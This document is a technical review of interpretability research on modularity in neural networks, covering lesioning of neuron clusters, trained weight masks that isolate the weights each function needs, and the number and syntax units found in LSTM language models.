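This formula gives a lower value when damage is uneven across subclusters. For example, if one subcluster does three times as much damage as its random groups and another does none, they score 1.5 and 0. The effect measure is then 0.75, even though the two did one and a half times as much damage as the random groups on average. A value a little below 1 therefore does not prove that the clusters matter less than random groups on average, whereas a value above 1 is stronger evidence that they matter more.

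### Some clusters matter more than random groups

The table gives the range of results across the four partitionings. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Network and images | Accuracy drop, F | Accuracy drop, effect measure | Class range, F | Visualization score, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.46 to 2.13 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 0.91 to 1.03 | 1.21 to 1.36 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.10 to 1.73 | 0.81 to 1.08 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 1.02 to 1.10 |
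| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 to 1.56 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.97 to 2.12 | 1.00 to 2.67 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29 to 1.42 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.13 | – |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 to 2.54 | 1.06 to 1.21 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 1.72 to 1.90 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | – | 1.87 to 2.23 |

For accuracy, 19 of the 20 combinations of network and partitioning were significant. The exception was the small CNN with each layer clustered by its weights (F = 1.10, p = 0.063). Only one partitioning of the small CNN had an effect measure above 1, and that measure was within two standard errors of 1. All four partitionings of the CIFAR-10 networks were significant, but their effect measures were below 1. The weakest of these results, again from clustering each layer by its weights, had a p-value of 0.021 with 16 clusters per network and was not significant with 8 or 12.

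In VGG-16, the strongest case, switching off clusters did between 13% and about 50% more damage than switching off random groups of neurons, based on the effect measures. Weight-based clusters did better than activation-based ones, so the weights alone carry some information about which neurons matter together.

Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers as often highly clusterable and locally specialized, which is a stronger claim than the lesion results support. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, more carefully concludes that some but not all of the groups that clustering finds are important and coherent.

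The results could also arise without specialization, because the random groups match a subcluster in size and layer but not in the individual importance of its neurons. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 32 do nothing and 32 contribute equally to accuracy. A clustering that put the working channels into two groups of 16 and the idle ones into two more would have an F of 1.86 and an effect measure of 0.67, even though none of the groups would have a distinct function. The F would be high because lesioning either working group would do more damage than lesioning any likely random mixture. The CIFAR-10 networks, clustered as a whole by weights, had an F of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68, which is the kind of result that such sorting produces.

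Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) give some reason to take this possibility seriously in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They switched off single channels of AlexNet and compared the damage with several properties of each channel. Only the total size of a channel's weights was associated with a larger loss of overall accuracy. Spectral clustering also uses the sizes of weights, so it might group channels with large weights together. Random groups matched for total weight would have tested this, but Hod and colleagues did not use them.

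Sorting neurons into strong and weak groups explains the VGG-16 results less well. If the damage from switching off each neuron added up, this sorting would raise some scores and lower others, and it could raise the average above 1 only if the strong neurons fell mostly into small clusters. Real modules would also raise the average, because a network may compensate for losing a few neurons from each of several functions but not for losing every neuron that performs one of them.

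### Clusters share features, but rarely classes

If the groups were modules for recognizing particular classes, lesioning one should hurt a few classes badly and spare the rest. Only 2 of the 20 combinations had a significantly wide range of damage across classes. Both were weight-based clusterings of the CIFAR-10 networks, with effect measures of only 0.41 and 0.69. A lesion that does nothing has a class range of zero, so a clustering that separated working channels from idle ones would also produce this result, even if no group served a particular class.

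In VGG-16 the clusters were less class-specific than random groups. Lesioning them did more damage overall, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. The Fisher statistics for class range were between 0.49 and 0.70, well under the chance value of 0.98. The output entropy results were consistent with the lesion results, reaching significance in only 4 of 20 combinations, three in the MLP and one in the CIFAR-10 networks, always with Fisher statistics below 1.25.

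Results differed for the visualization score, which was significant in 15 of 20 combinations. The largest effects came from the activation-based clusters of the CIFAR-10 networks, whose effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38 mean that an optimized image excited them about twice as strongly as random groups. That finding is partly circular, because the clustering had selected neurons whose activations rise and fall together, or in exact opposition, and the score counts strong negative activations as well as positive ones. The weight-based clusters of VGG-16 and VGG-19 are better evidence because the clustering used no activations, and the optimized images still excited these clusters roughly 10% to 20% more than random groups. No partitioning of the small CNN produced a significant result.

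Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that don't correspond to classes. For instance, a cluster might respond to wheels, which help to identify many kinds of vehicle. This would fit Lange and colleagues' finding that grouping neurons by their responses to inputs produces very different groups from grouping them by their effects on outputs.

In the "halves" task, a network adds two digits shown side by side, so processing a single digit is a concrete example of such a sub-task. Hod and colleagues correlated each first-layer neuron of their MLPs with every input pixel, flipped signs where necessary so that neurons with opposite correlations wouldn't cancel out, and averaged the results within each cluster. Almost every cluster depended mainly on one half of the image, and random groups of neurons were less one-sided. But the comparison was made by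 eye, in the layer closest to the pixels, and on a task that the experimenters had themselves divided in two.

A shortage of class-specific neurons doesn't explain the negative result. In an AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, one channel responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Switching off a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Switching off any one of more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues then removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing ten channels this way lowered accuracy on that class by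 more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random channels made almost no difference.

The channels that matter for a class may therefore lie in different clusters, or share a cluster with channels that matter for other classes. If they share a cluster, lesioning it would hurt many classes at once, and the class range would stay small. The two studies used different networks, so they don't prove that this happens in VGG-16. But their results are compatible, because a network can depend on a handful of neurons for one class without wiring them together. Csordás and colleagues likewise found class-exclusive weights without using clustering.

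It is also not obvious that modules should follow classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, treat it as an open question whether a network needs class-selective neurons to learn at all. However, different training can produce a class-based division. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, added a term to the training objective that discourages interaction between clusters. The clusters then learned separate, smaller circuits (sets of connected neurons that carry out a computation) for the CIFAR-10 labels. Because the training rewarded this separation, the result does not change the negative finding for ordinary training.

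### Why damage does not identify a job

A group of neurons that meets the three conditions for an ideal module will be important and coherent, but a group can have both properties without meeting the conditions. A group can be important because it does several unrelated things, or because it passes on information that every later computation needs. If two groups both perform a sub-task well and the network needs only one of them, lesioning them one at a time would make both seem unimportant.

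High visualization scores are similarly ambiguous. Each channel in a CNN responds to its pattern anywhere in the image, so an optimized image could excite two unrelated channels by containing stripes in one corner and curves in another. Comparing with random groups removes part of this problem, because they can benefit from mixed images too. But the comparison can't show that a higher score comes from a single feature, let alone one that a person would recognize.

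Lesioning a group by setting its weights to zero removes the information it carried, but it also gives later layers a combination of inputs they may never have received in training, which may cause some of the damage. Replacing the group's activity with its average, as Watanabe and colleagues did, keeps later inputs closer to normal and gives a better estimate of how much the network relied on that information.

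Overall accuracy can also hide a lesion's effects, as the bed channel shows, and the damage depends on the layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a tenth of the filters from one layer of VGG-19 at a time. Accuracy on one class fell much more than on the others after lesions in two of the layers, but less than on the others after lesions in a third. For some classes, accuracy improved, probably because the removed filters had favoured competing classes. A change in accuracy therefore reflects how the remaining filters work without the removed ones, as well as what the removed ones did before.

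Hod and colleagues acknowledge that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of a module that people can understand, and that their method identifies neither a group's sub-task nor its relationships with other groups. To establish what a group does, an experimenter has to propose a function and then show that lesioning the group damages that function while leaving others largely intact. The classes of an image dataset are convenient functions to test because every test image already has a label, but they mostly did not match what the groups in these networks did. Later lesion experiments used a network trained to recognize both faces and objects, so experimenters could compare the effects on two known tasks.

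## Finding the weights each function needs: masks on LSTMs and convolutional networks

Clustering finds a group of neurons first, and the analyst then has to work out what the group does. Csordás and colleagues instead start with a function that a trained network can already perform, such as adding two numbers, and search for the weights the network needs to perform it. The result is a weight mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes or keeps each weight and changes nothing else.

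Masking weights rather than neurons can separate two functions that share an LSTM gate, whereas a lesion of the gate's neurons would damage both. But the MLPs in the main arithmetic experiments have four million weights between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, too many to switch off one at a time, so the experimenters find the mask by training it.

### How to train a mask

The experimenters train the network normally, then freeze its weights. They give each weight w one adjustable number, its logit l, and keep the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight.

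The mask contains only zeros and ones. If it could contain fractions, training could rescale the weights, and this might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. At each training step, the program therefore draws a zero or a one for every weight, using two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

b = 1 if s > 0.5, and b = 0 otherwise

The first line is called the Gumbel-Sigmoid. Its temperature, τ, controls how close s usually comes to 0 or 1. The network then runs with w × b in place of w.

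This procedure keeps each weight with exactly the intended probability, σ(l). The value of s exceeds 0.5 when l is greater than log(log U₁ / log U₂), which rearranges to U₁ > U₂ᵏ with k = eˡ. For a given U₂, this happens with probability 1 − U₂ᵏ. The average of U₂ᵏ over all values of U₂ is 1/(k + 1), so b equals 1 with probability 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1), which is σ(l). The temperature does not affect this probability, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

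Training adjusts each logit according to how a small change in it would affect the error. But b jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the logit usually doesn't change b. With the straight-through estimator, the program still uses b to compute the network's outputs, but approximates the adjustments by treating b as if it were s, which varies smoothly.

Minimizing the error on the chosen function would not by itself remove harmless weights, so the experimenters add a penalty to that error, equal to α times the sum of all the logits. The penalty pushes every logit down, and a logit stays high only if removing its weight would raise the error enough. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities are close to 0 or 1 by then, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

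The value of α matters more. If it is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and the functions appear to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the masks remove weights that the functions need. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the network's whole task. They raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it slightly until the masked network performs well enough, for example at more than 95% of its original level.

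A mask trained on addition identifies weights that are enough for addition. To test whether the rest of the network works without them, the experimenters invert the mask, which removes those weights and keeps all the others. If addition and multiplication use separate weights, this should destroy addition and leave multiplication intact. The test works only for entirely separate functions, because removing any weights they share damages both.

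### Two measures of overlap

Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap between two masks in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same overlap by the number of weights that the smaller mask keeps.

Suppose addition needs 100 weights, multiplication needs 380, and 80 weights appear in both masks. The union contains 100 + 380 − 80 = 400 weights, so the IoU is 80/400 = 0.20, while the IoMin is 80/100 = 0.80. The high IoMin reflects that multiplication uses all but 20 of addition's weights, whereas the low IoU suggests that the functions are mostly separate. With masks of these sizes, the IoU cannot exceed 100/380, or about 0.26, even if multiplication uses every addition weight.

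Nobody knows how much overlap a modular network should have, so the experimenters prefer to rely on how accuracy changes when they remove weights. They also found that networks too small for their task share more weights between functions.

### Addition and multiplication

To test for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which to perform. This setup favours shared weights, so any separation has to come from training.

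Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the ratio in the example above is a measured one. In both MLPs and LSTMs, the two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The experimenters suggest that the shared input and output weights may help select the operation.

With a mask trained for one operation, the networks almost never performed the other correctly. An MLP with the addition mask tended to add the numbers even when instructed to multiply. An LSTM tended to output a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations are more entangled than the MLP's.

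Inverting the masks supports that reading. When Csordás and colleagues removed the addition weights from the MLPs, accuracy fell to 13% on addition and from 100% to 69% on multiplication. In the LSTMs, removing the addition weights reduced multiplication accuracy to 6%. Removing the multiplication weights ruined accuracy on both operations in both kinds of network. Some of this damage is unavoidable, because the removed weights include input and output weights that both operations use. Still, the networks are far from having modules that an engineer could remove or replace one at a time, and the researchers doubt that the separation is enough to prevent one skill from interfering with another.

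### The same sum in two places

The test for reuse gives the network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and requires it to output both a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Each pair has its own input and output neurons. Both sums apply the same function to the same range of numbers, so one adder in the hidden layers could compute both.

An MLP processes its whole input at once, so it could not use one adder for two sums in the same pass. The experimenters therefore ran it twice, once for each pair, with the other pair's inputs set to zero. They tested LSTMs on two versions of the task. In the first, both pairs were present at every step, so the network could in principle calculate the sums one after the other. In the second, the pairs appeared in turn, which removed any reason to calculate the sums together.

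The table gives the accuracy after inverting each mask, as Csordás and colleagues report it. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | First pair's | 20% | 94% |
| MLP | Second pair's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, pairs together | First pair's | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, pairs together | Second pair's | 99% | 2% |
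| LSTM, pairs in turn | First pair's | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, pairs in turn | Second pair's | 99% | 3% |

The LSTM still added the second pair perfectly after losing every weight in the first pair's mask, so it had learned addition twice, once for each pair. The weights for these two additions were also much easier to separate than those for addition and multiplication. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends mostly on whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs, and much less on whether they perform the same operation.

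Part of this separation is trivial. The pairs have different input and output neurons, so their masks can't overlap in the first and last layers, and removing a pair's input weights is enough to stop the network from adding it. A second test therefore used the inverted mask only in the hidden layers, with a mask trained on both sums in the outer layers. Without the first pair's hidden weights, the LSTM that received both pairs together scored 16% on the first pair and 97% on the second, while the MLP scored 7% and 62%. This suggests that the hidden weights are largely separate too, though less cleanly in the MLP.

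Low overlap could also mean that the method is bad at detecting shared weights. To check this, the experimenters took a trained MLP and copied one pair's input and output weights onto the other pair's connections, so that both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same form. The new masks for the two pairs shared almost all their hidden weights. This shows that one set of hidden weights can serve both sums and that the method can detect this sharing, although ordinary training did not produce it.

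A more realistic test used MNIST digits with scrambled pixels. An MLP learned eleven tasks in sequence, each with its own fixed scrambling. After each task, the experimenters froze the weights that the task's mask had kept and made the rest available for the next one. They trained the masks and weights together and left the first layer completely free each time. A new first layer could undo the new scrambling and pass the digit on to the existing later layers, so all the later weights could in principle be reused, but tasks shared less than 20% of them while the network still had free weights. Sharing increased once a layer ran out of free weights, beginning with the small output layer.

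Giving old weights a starting probability of 0.88 and unused weights 0.27 increased sharing considerably in the later layers. But the experimenters had to know in advance which old weights would be useful, and that information is not normally available to a network.

Csordás and colleagues conclude mainly from these results that specialization appears in ordinary networks but reuse does not. The evidence for specialization is weaker, because removing the weights for either addition or multiplication also badly impairs the other. The lack of reuse is well supported for these small networks, which have plenty of spare weights, although researchers have since found arithmetic features that large language models use in more than one context.

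### Why reuse might fail

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse modules because they have difficulty routing data to them. For example, suppose a network calculates a × b and (c + d) × e. To use one multiplier for both, it has to bring a to the multiplier in one case and c + d in the other, in the same form each time, and then send the two products to different places. A standard network can only move a number by passing it through weights, which usually change how the network represents it. Unless training finds weights that deliver both inputs in the same form, a second multiplier is easier to learn.

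The copying control fits this hypothesis, because the hidden weights served both sums once the experimenters made the inputs arrive in the same form. But it does not rule out a simpler explanation, that a network with spare weights can learn a function twice because nothing in its training favours a single copy. The scrambled-digit result is consistent with this explanation, since sharing rose when free weights ran out. The hypothesis would call for a better routing mechanism and the simpler explanation for a penalty on duplication, but none of the mask experiments distinguishes between the two.

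Attention layers move information, but they don't fully solve the problem, because a transformer normally has different weights in each layer. It can use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, because it can calculate them at the same time in the same layer. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer with its own weights. Csordás and colleagues also point out that attention moves whole lists of numbers, while a module may need to work on only part of a list.

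### Commands and school mathematics

Without reuse, a network may learn every part of a problem and still fail when the parts appear in a new combination. SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", was built to expose this failure. In its "add jump" version, the training examples contain "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in longer commands. The test examples use "jump" in longer commands. The "length" version tests networks on outputs longer than any in training. Earlier studies had found that ordinary networks do poorly on both.

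There are two possible reasons. The network might have learned a general rule for "twice" but failed to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk", or it might have learned no general rule, only patterns that indicate when to output each move. To distinguish these, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all the commands, including combinations with "jump", and both learned to handle them all. They then trained masks using only the restricted training examples and tested the masked networks on the commands missing from those examples.

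Accuracy on the test commands dropped sharply. The training examples contain enough information to work out every rule, so if the networks had used general rules, a mask that kept the weights for those rules should also have worked on the test commands. Instead, the masks removed weights needed only for the combinations missing from the training examples. In the LSTM's output layer, the "add jump" mask removed almost half of the weights leading to the output for jumping.

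A transformer trained on high-school mathematics showed the same tendency. The experimenters trained it separately on five kinds of problem, including sorting numbers, solving linear equations and differentiating polynomials, each with easy, medium and hard examples. Masks trained only on easy examples did worse on hard ones than masks trained on all levels, although the same mathematical rules apply to easy and hard problems. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

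The SCAN result supports the pattern explanation, but it doesn't show how much of their computation the networks duplicate. A network could have a general procedure for "twice" and a few weights that connect "jump" to it. If the mask's training examples contained "jump" only on its own, they would not use those weights, so the penalty would remove them and accuracy would collapse even though the general procedure was intact. Ruling this out would require training a mask on "twice" with some verbs and testing it on others. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, raise a similar objection, noting that nobody had looked for a subnetwork that performs a general "repeat" operation.

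Some of SCAN's difficulty also comes from how transformers record word order, which has nothing to do with modules. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) examined why transformers fail on longer outputs. The standard way to record word order gives every position its own code, so a network trained on short outputs learns to stop at particular positions. Using relative positions, which record only how far apart two words are, largely removes this problem.

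The experimenters combined this change with layers that all share the same weights, which let the network apply an operation at any depth without relearning it. When training outputs had up to 26 moves, median accuracy on longer outputs was 29% for an ordinary transformer, 61% with relative positions, 21% with shared layers and 100% with both. At SCAN's standard limit of 22 moves, even the best version reached only 20%. The lower limit completely removes from training some combinations of commands that make up 80% of the test. The change therefore solved the stopping problem but not the problem of unseen combinations. The study tested only the "length" version of SCAN, not "add jump".

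On other datasets, shared layers often helped. Accuracy on new combinations of list operations, such as reversing and copying, rose from 87% to 93% with shared layers, and to 96% when the networks also had relative positions. Shared layers slightly reduced accuracy on a task that involves converting English sentences into logical formulas. The designers built reuse into these networks, so the gains show that reuse can be valuable, but not that it emerges. The gains also affect how to interpret the earlier masks. The transformer that Csordás and colleagues masked used the standard position codes, so some of the weights it needed for long outputs may have handled later positions rather than new combinations.

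### Weights that serve one class

Image classifiers are a harder test for specialization, because one set of edge and texture detectors can help recognize almost anything. Csordás and colleagues trained a small CNN with four convolutional layers, and the much deeper ResNet-110, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They first trained a control mask on all ten classes. They then trained ten more masks, each on images from all but one class, and tested each one on all ten classes. The penalty should remove any weights that only the missing class needs. They used the control mask for the output layer throughout, so the network could still predict the missing class.

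Removing the weights for one class reduced accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% in the small CNN and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, while the other classes lost little. Without dropout, the reduction in the small CNN was roughly 30% to 40% smaller. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Cats and dogs were closely linked, and removing the weights exclusive to one of them improved accuracy on the other.

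The design may exaggerate how exclusive these weights are. When the mask trains on only the nine other classes, "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer. Even without the penalty, training therefore pushes the mask to remove weights that make this answer more likely, including some that help the other classes a little.

This finding can be reconciled with that of Hod and colleagues, whose lesions of neuron clusters rarely singled out particular classes, because a mask removes individual weights while a lesion removes whole neurons. Suppose a channel receives 100 weights, of which 90 help with every class and 10 help only with aeroplanes. A mask can remove just those 10 and impair only the recognition of aeroplanes, whereas a lesion of the channel removes all 100 and impairs every class. A lesion of the whole cluster does the same to many channels at once. A network can therefore have weights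 for a single class without having a cluster of neurons for it.

Later work on AlexNet suggests that a class relies on many shared weights as well. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a separate circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories without training masks. For each category, they estimated every weight's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change would affect the category's output. They averaged these scores over several images, then removed the lowest-scoring weights until accuracy fell below a set limit. They also adjusted one constant per circuit to correct for any overall shift in the output.

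With an average of 45.3% of the weights removed, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy on new images after a correction for false alarms, compared with 52.3% for the full network. A few pairs of categories had clearly separate circuits, but most circuits overlapped heavily. Some overlap is inevitable because each circuit kept about 55% of the weights, and two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.38. Andrade and Konkle call this organization "semi-modular". They tested whether each circuit was enough for its category, but did not remove circuits to see which other categories lost accuracy, so the results don't show how many weights are exclusive to one category.

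Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, extract class circuits from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They select connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks rather than single weights. Their reason is similar to that of Csordás and colleagues, which is that one component can take part in several circuits through different connections. They also remove connections more gently, by replacing each connection's signal with the one the network produces after software paints the object out of the image, rather than setting it to zero. Their circuits preserve most of the network's performance on the class and are up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods.

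### What a mask can prove

Hattie Zhou and co-workers showed in 2019 that masking can isolate a working subnetwork even in a network with random weights, because a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that some happen to be useful. This is a serious objection to the mask method, because the weights kept by a mask for addition might be able to add on their own even if the trained network never used them to add.

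Csordás and colleagues tested whether masks assemble new functions by applying trained masks to about half of a network's layers and leaving the rest unmasked. If a mask had assembled a new function, the unmasked layers probably couldn't use the masked layers' outputs. In several of their networks, including the SCAN transformer and the small CNN, accuracy usually fell only a little. It fell much further in the large MLP trained on double addition when they masked its early layers, but a smaller MLP behaved like the other networks. The masks were also stable. Two masks trained separately on the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes had an average IoU of 93%.

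The inverted masks are stronger evidence against this objection. If the first pair's mask had picked out an accidental adder, the LSTM should still have been able to add that pair without those weights, because the real adder would remain. Instead, accuracy on the first pair fell to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%.

Another experiment complicates this reply. Csordás and colleagues again inverted the mask only in the hidden layers, but this time kept every weight in the input and output layers. The networks then scored around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. The researchers suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each compute the sum, but they leave the question open. If they are right, a mask finds one of several sufficient sets of weights, and the network learned the same sum more than twice.

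Such redundancy could also distort the overlap figures, since two masks might select different copies of a computation that works for both sums. The copying control is evidence against this, because two separately trained masks selected the same hidden weights in that test.

Lepori and colleagues made the comparison with random networks a regular part of the method. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images of simple shapes. In one version, three of the images show one shape inside another with the two touching, and the fourth breaks this combined rule. A network could solve this by learning the whole arrangement, or by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the results. Other versions paired either "inside" or "touching" with the number of shapes. For language, the networks had to find the ungrammatical sentence among four, where grammaticality depended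 on whether two words, such as a subject and its verb, were both singular or both plural.

The experimenters trained a mask for each part of the rule. The training was deterministic, with each mask value starting as a fraction and gradually becoming zero or one. They then tested the network without the weights in one mask at a time. In a modular network, removing the "inside" weights should lower accuracy when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule, but not when it breaks the "touching" rule.

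The networks were ResNet50, a wider version of it, and BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers. A vision transformer was excluded because it never reached the required 90% accuracy. In most cases, removing the weights for one part of the task harmed performance on that part more than on the other.

They then trained masks on random networks. Many of these masks also produced subnetworks that handled one part of the rule better than the other, so finding such a subnetwork is poor evidence of a module. Removing the subnetwork's weights was more informative. In random ResNet50s, this reduced accuracy on both parts to chance. In random BERTs, it often did more harm to the part the subnetwork handled worse, which is the opposite of what would be expected in a modular network.

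Lepori and colleagues compared trained and random networks on ten parts of rules, six in ResNet50 and four in BERT-Small. For seven of the ten, the effect of removal differed significantly between the trained and random networks. The three exceptions were all in ResNet50: both parts of the "inside and touching" rule, and the number of shapes when combined with touching. Pre-training on general text helped BERT-Small separate the parts of a rule more reliably, but pre-training on the image data did not clearly help ResNet50.

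These results support modularity more strongly than those of Csordás and colleagues, but the method may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings for each mask. Among those that produced an accurate subnetwork, they chose the combination for which removing the subnetwork best separated the two parts on validation data. They then used the same settings on the random networks. A stricter control would have repeated the search for those networks.

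Their overlap figures are also weaker evidence of separate modules than they appear. In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and number, the weights that recurred in every "inside" mask and those that recurred in every number mask had an IoU between 0.03 and 0.12 in the convolutional layers. But the individual masks kept about 27% and 15% of the weights they covered, respectively, and two random selections of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11, which is roughly as low. The case for separate modules therefore rests on the effects of removal.

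The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lepori and colleagues tested for specialization, which Csordás and colleagues also found to some degree. Lepori and colleagues didn't test whether a network learns to use one module in two places. Their networks apply the same weights to each of the four images separately, so a detector for "inside" works on all four by design.

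## Recording from the units of recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, so an experimenter can record each unit's activity at every step, much as physiologists record from neurons in an animal. The recordings show when a unit carries a piece of information, and the experimenter can then lesion the unit to test whether the network uses that information. Some of this work studies LSTMs that predict the next word of ordinary text. The rest studies simpler recurrent networks, without gates, that perform short tasks borrowed from neuroscience.

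### Grammatical number in an LSTM

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". To predict "greets", a network has to keep the information that "boy" is singular while it reads "cars". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues investigated how an LSTM does this. The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement.

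The experimenters gave the network the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the verb. An answer was correct if the right form was more probable, so guessing would score 50%. They generated seven kinds of sentences, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and also used a set of natural sentences.

They then switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn. Without unit 776, the network was less accurate at agreement with plural subjects, and without unit 988, it was less accurate with singular ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

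| Words between subject and verb | Subject | Other noun | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "openly and deliberately" | Singular | None | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| "openly and deliberately" | Plural | None | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| "near Pat" | Plural | Singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| "near the cars" | Singular | Plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "near the car" | Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
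| "near the cars" | Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "near the cars kindly" | Singular | Plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| "near the car kindly" | Plural | Singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Natural sentences | Mixed | Mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

No other unit had a comparable effect. When the verb followed its subject directly, or after one or two plain adverbs, neither lesion did much harm. The natural sentences would have revealed unit 776 but not unit 988, so finding both required sentences built to separate singular from plural subjects.

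Recordings from the two units showed how they work. An LSTM updates each memory cell by the rule

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t C̃_t

where C_t is the cell's content after word t, C̃_t is the new material on offer, and f_t and i_t are the forget gate and the input gate, which take values between 0 and 1. With the input gate closed, a forget gate of 0.99 preserves 95% of the content over five words, while a forget gate of 0.5 preserves 3%. In both number units, the input gate opens at the subject and then closes, and the forget gate stays high until the verb, so the noun in between leaves the stored number almost untouched. The units' outgoing weights also push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions, as they should if the units select the verb.

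### What controls the gates

Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units follow the structure of the sentence and set these gates. To find them, they trained a regression to predict syntactic depth from the activity of all the units. Depth is roughly the number of phrases begun but not yet finished, and they sampled words so that depth was unrelated to position in the sentence. The regression explained 85% of the variance in depth on held-out sentences, and a small set of units had unusually large weights. Lesioning the whole set reduced accuracy on sentences with an interfering noun more than lesioning random sets of the same size, although one of the five reported comparisons fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

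Activity in one of these units, unit 1150, climbs from the subject to the verb, even when a clause with its own verb comes between them, and drops sharply immediately afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of the number units lie 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates lie 16.2 and 7.2 below it. High activity in unit 1150 therefore preserves the stored number, and the drop after the verb allows the cells to store a new one.

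The experimenters identified unit 1150 using syntactic depth, without reference to the number units, so its strong connections to them are good evidence of a real circuit. However, lesioning unit 1150 alone did not consistently bring agreement accuracy close to chance, so its control is only partial, and other units probably help to control the gates.

The network also has a cruder way to handle number, using units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Because of these units, a linear classifier could decode the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words, but its answers reversed around the next noun. Lakretz and colleagues found ten such short-range units. Lesioning all ten damaged agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than lesioning random groups of ten, which explains why the network still handles those sentences without unit 776 or 988.

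### Predicting where the mechanism fails

If so few units carry number over a distance, they should be unable to carry two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction on Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They first checked that the mechanism was not unique to one network, using 20 LSTMs trained on the same text from different random starting weights.

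The experimenters ranked each network's units by the damage each caused when removed alone, then removed the highest-ranked units together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and every network reached chance before four were removed. Removing more units lowered accuracy to about 10%, because the networks then chose the singular verb almost every time. In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates of the most important unit behaved as they had in English. In seven of those, a single unit stored both singular and plural, as values of opposite sign. Gender agreement also depended on very few units. The mechanism is therefore reliable, but its division among units varies between networks. The experimenters did not look for syntax units in Italian, so the evidence about control comes from the English work.

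The critical sentences have one dependency inside another, as in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to hold the number of "boy" until it reaches "knows". In between, it also has to hold the number of "farmer" until "watches", despite the distracting "fathers". Because the long-range store is already full, the 2020 study predicted that the outer verb would be correct and the inner verb would often be wrong. If no noun separates the inner subject from its verb, the short-range units should be able to help with the inner verb.

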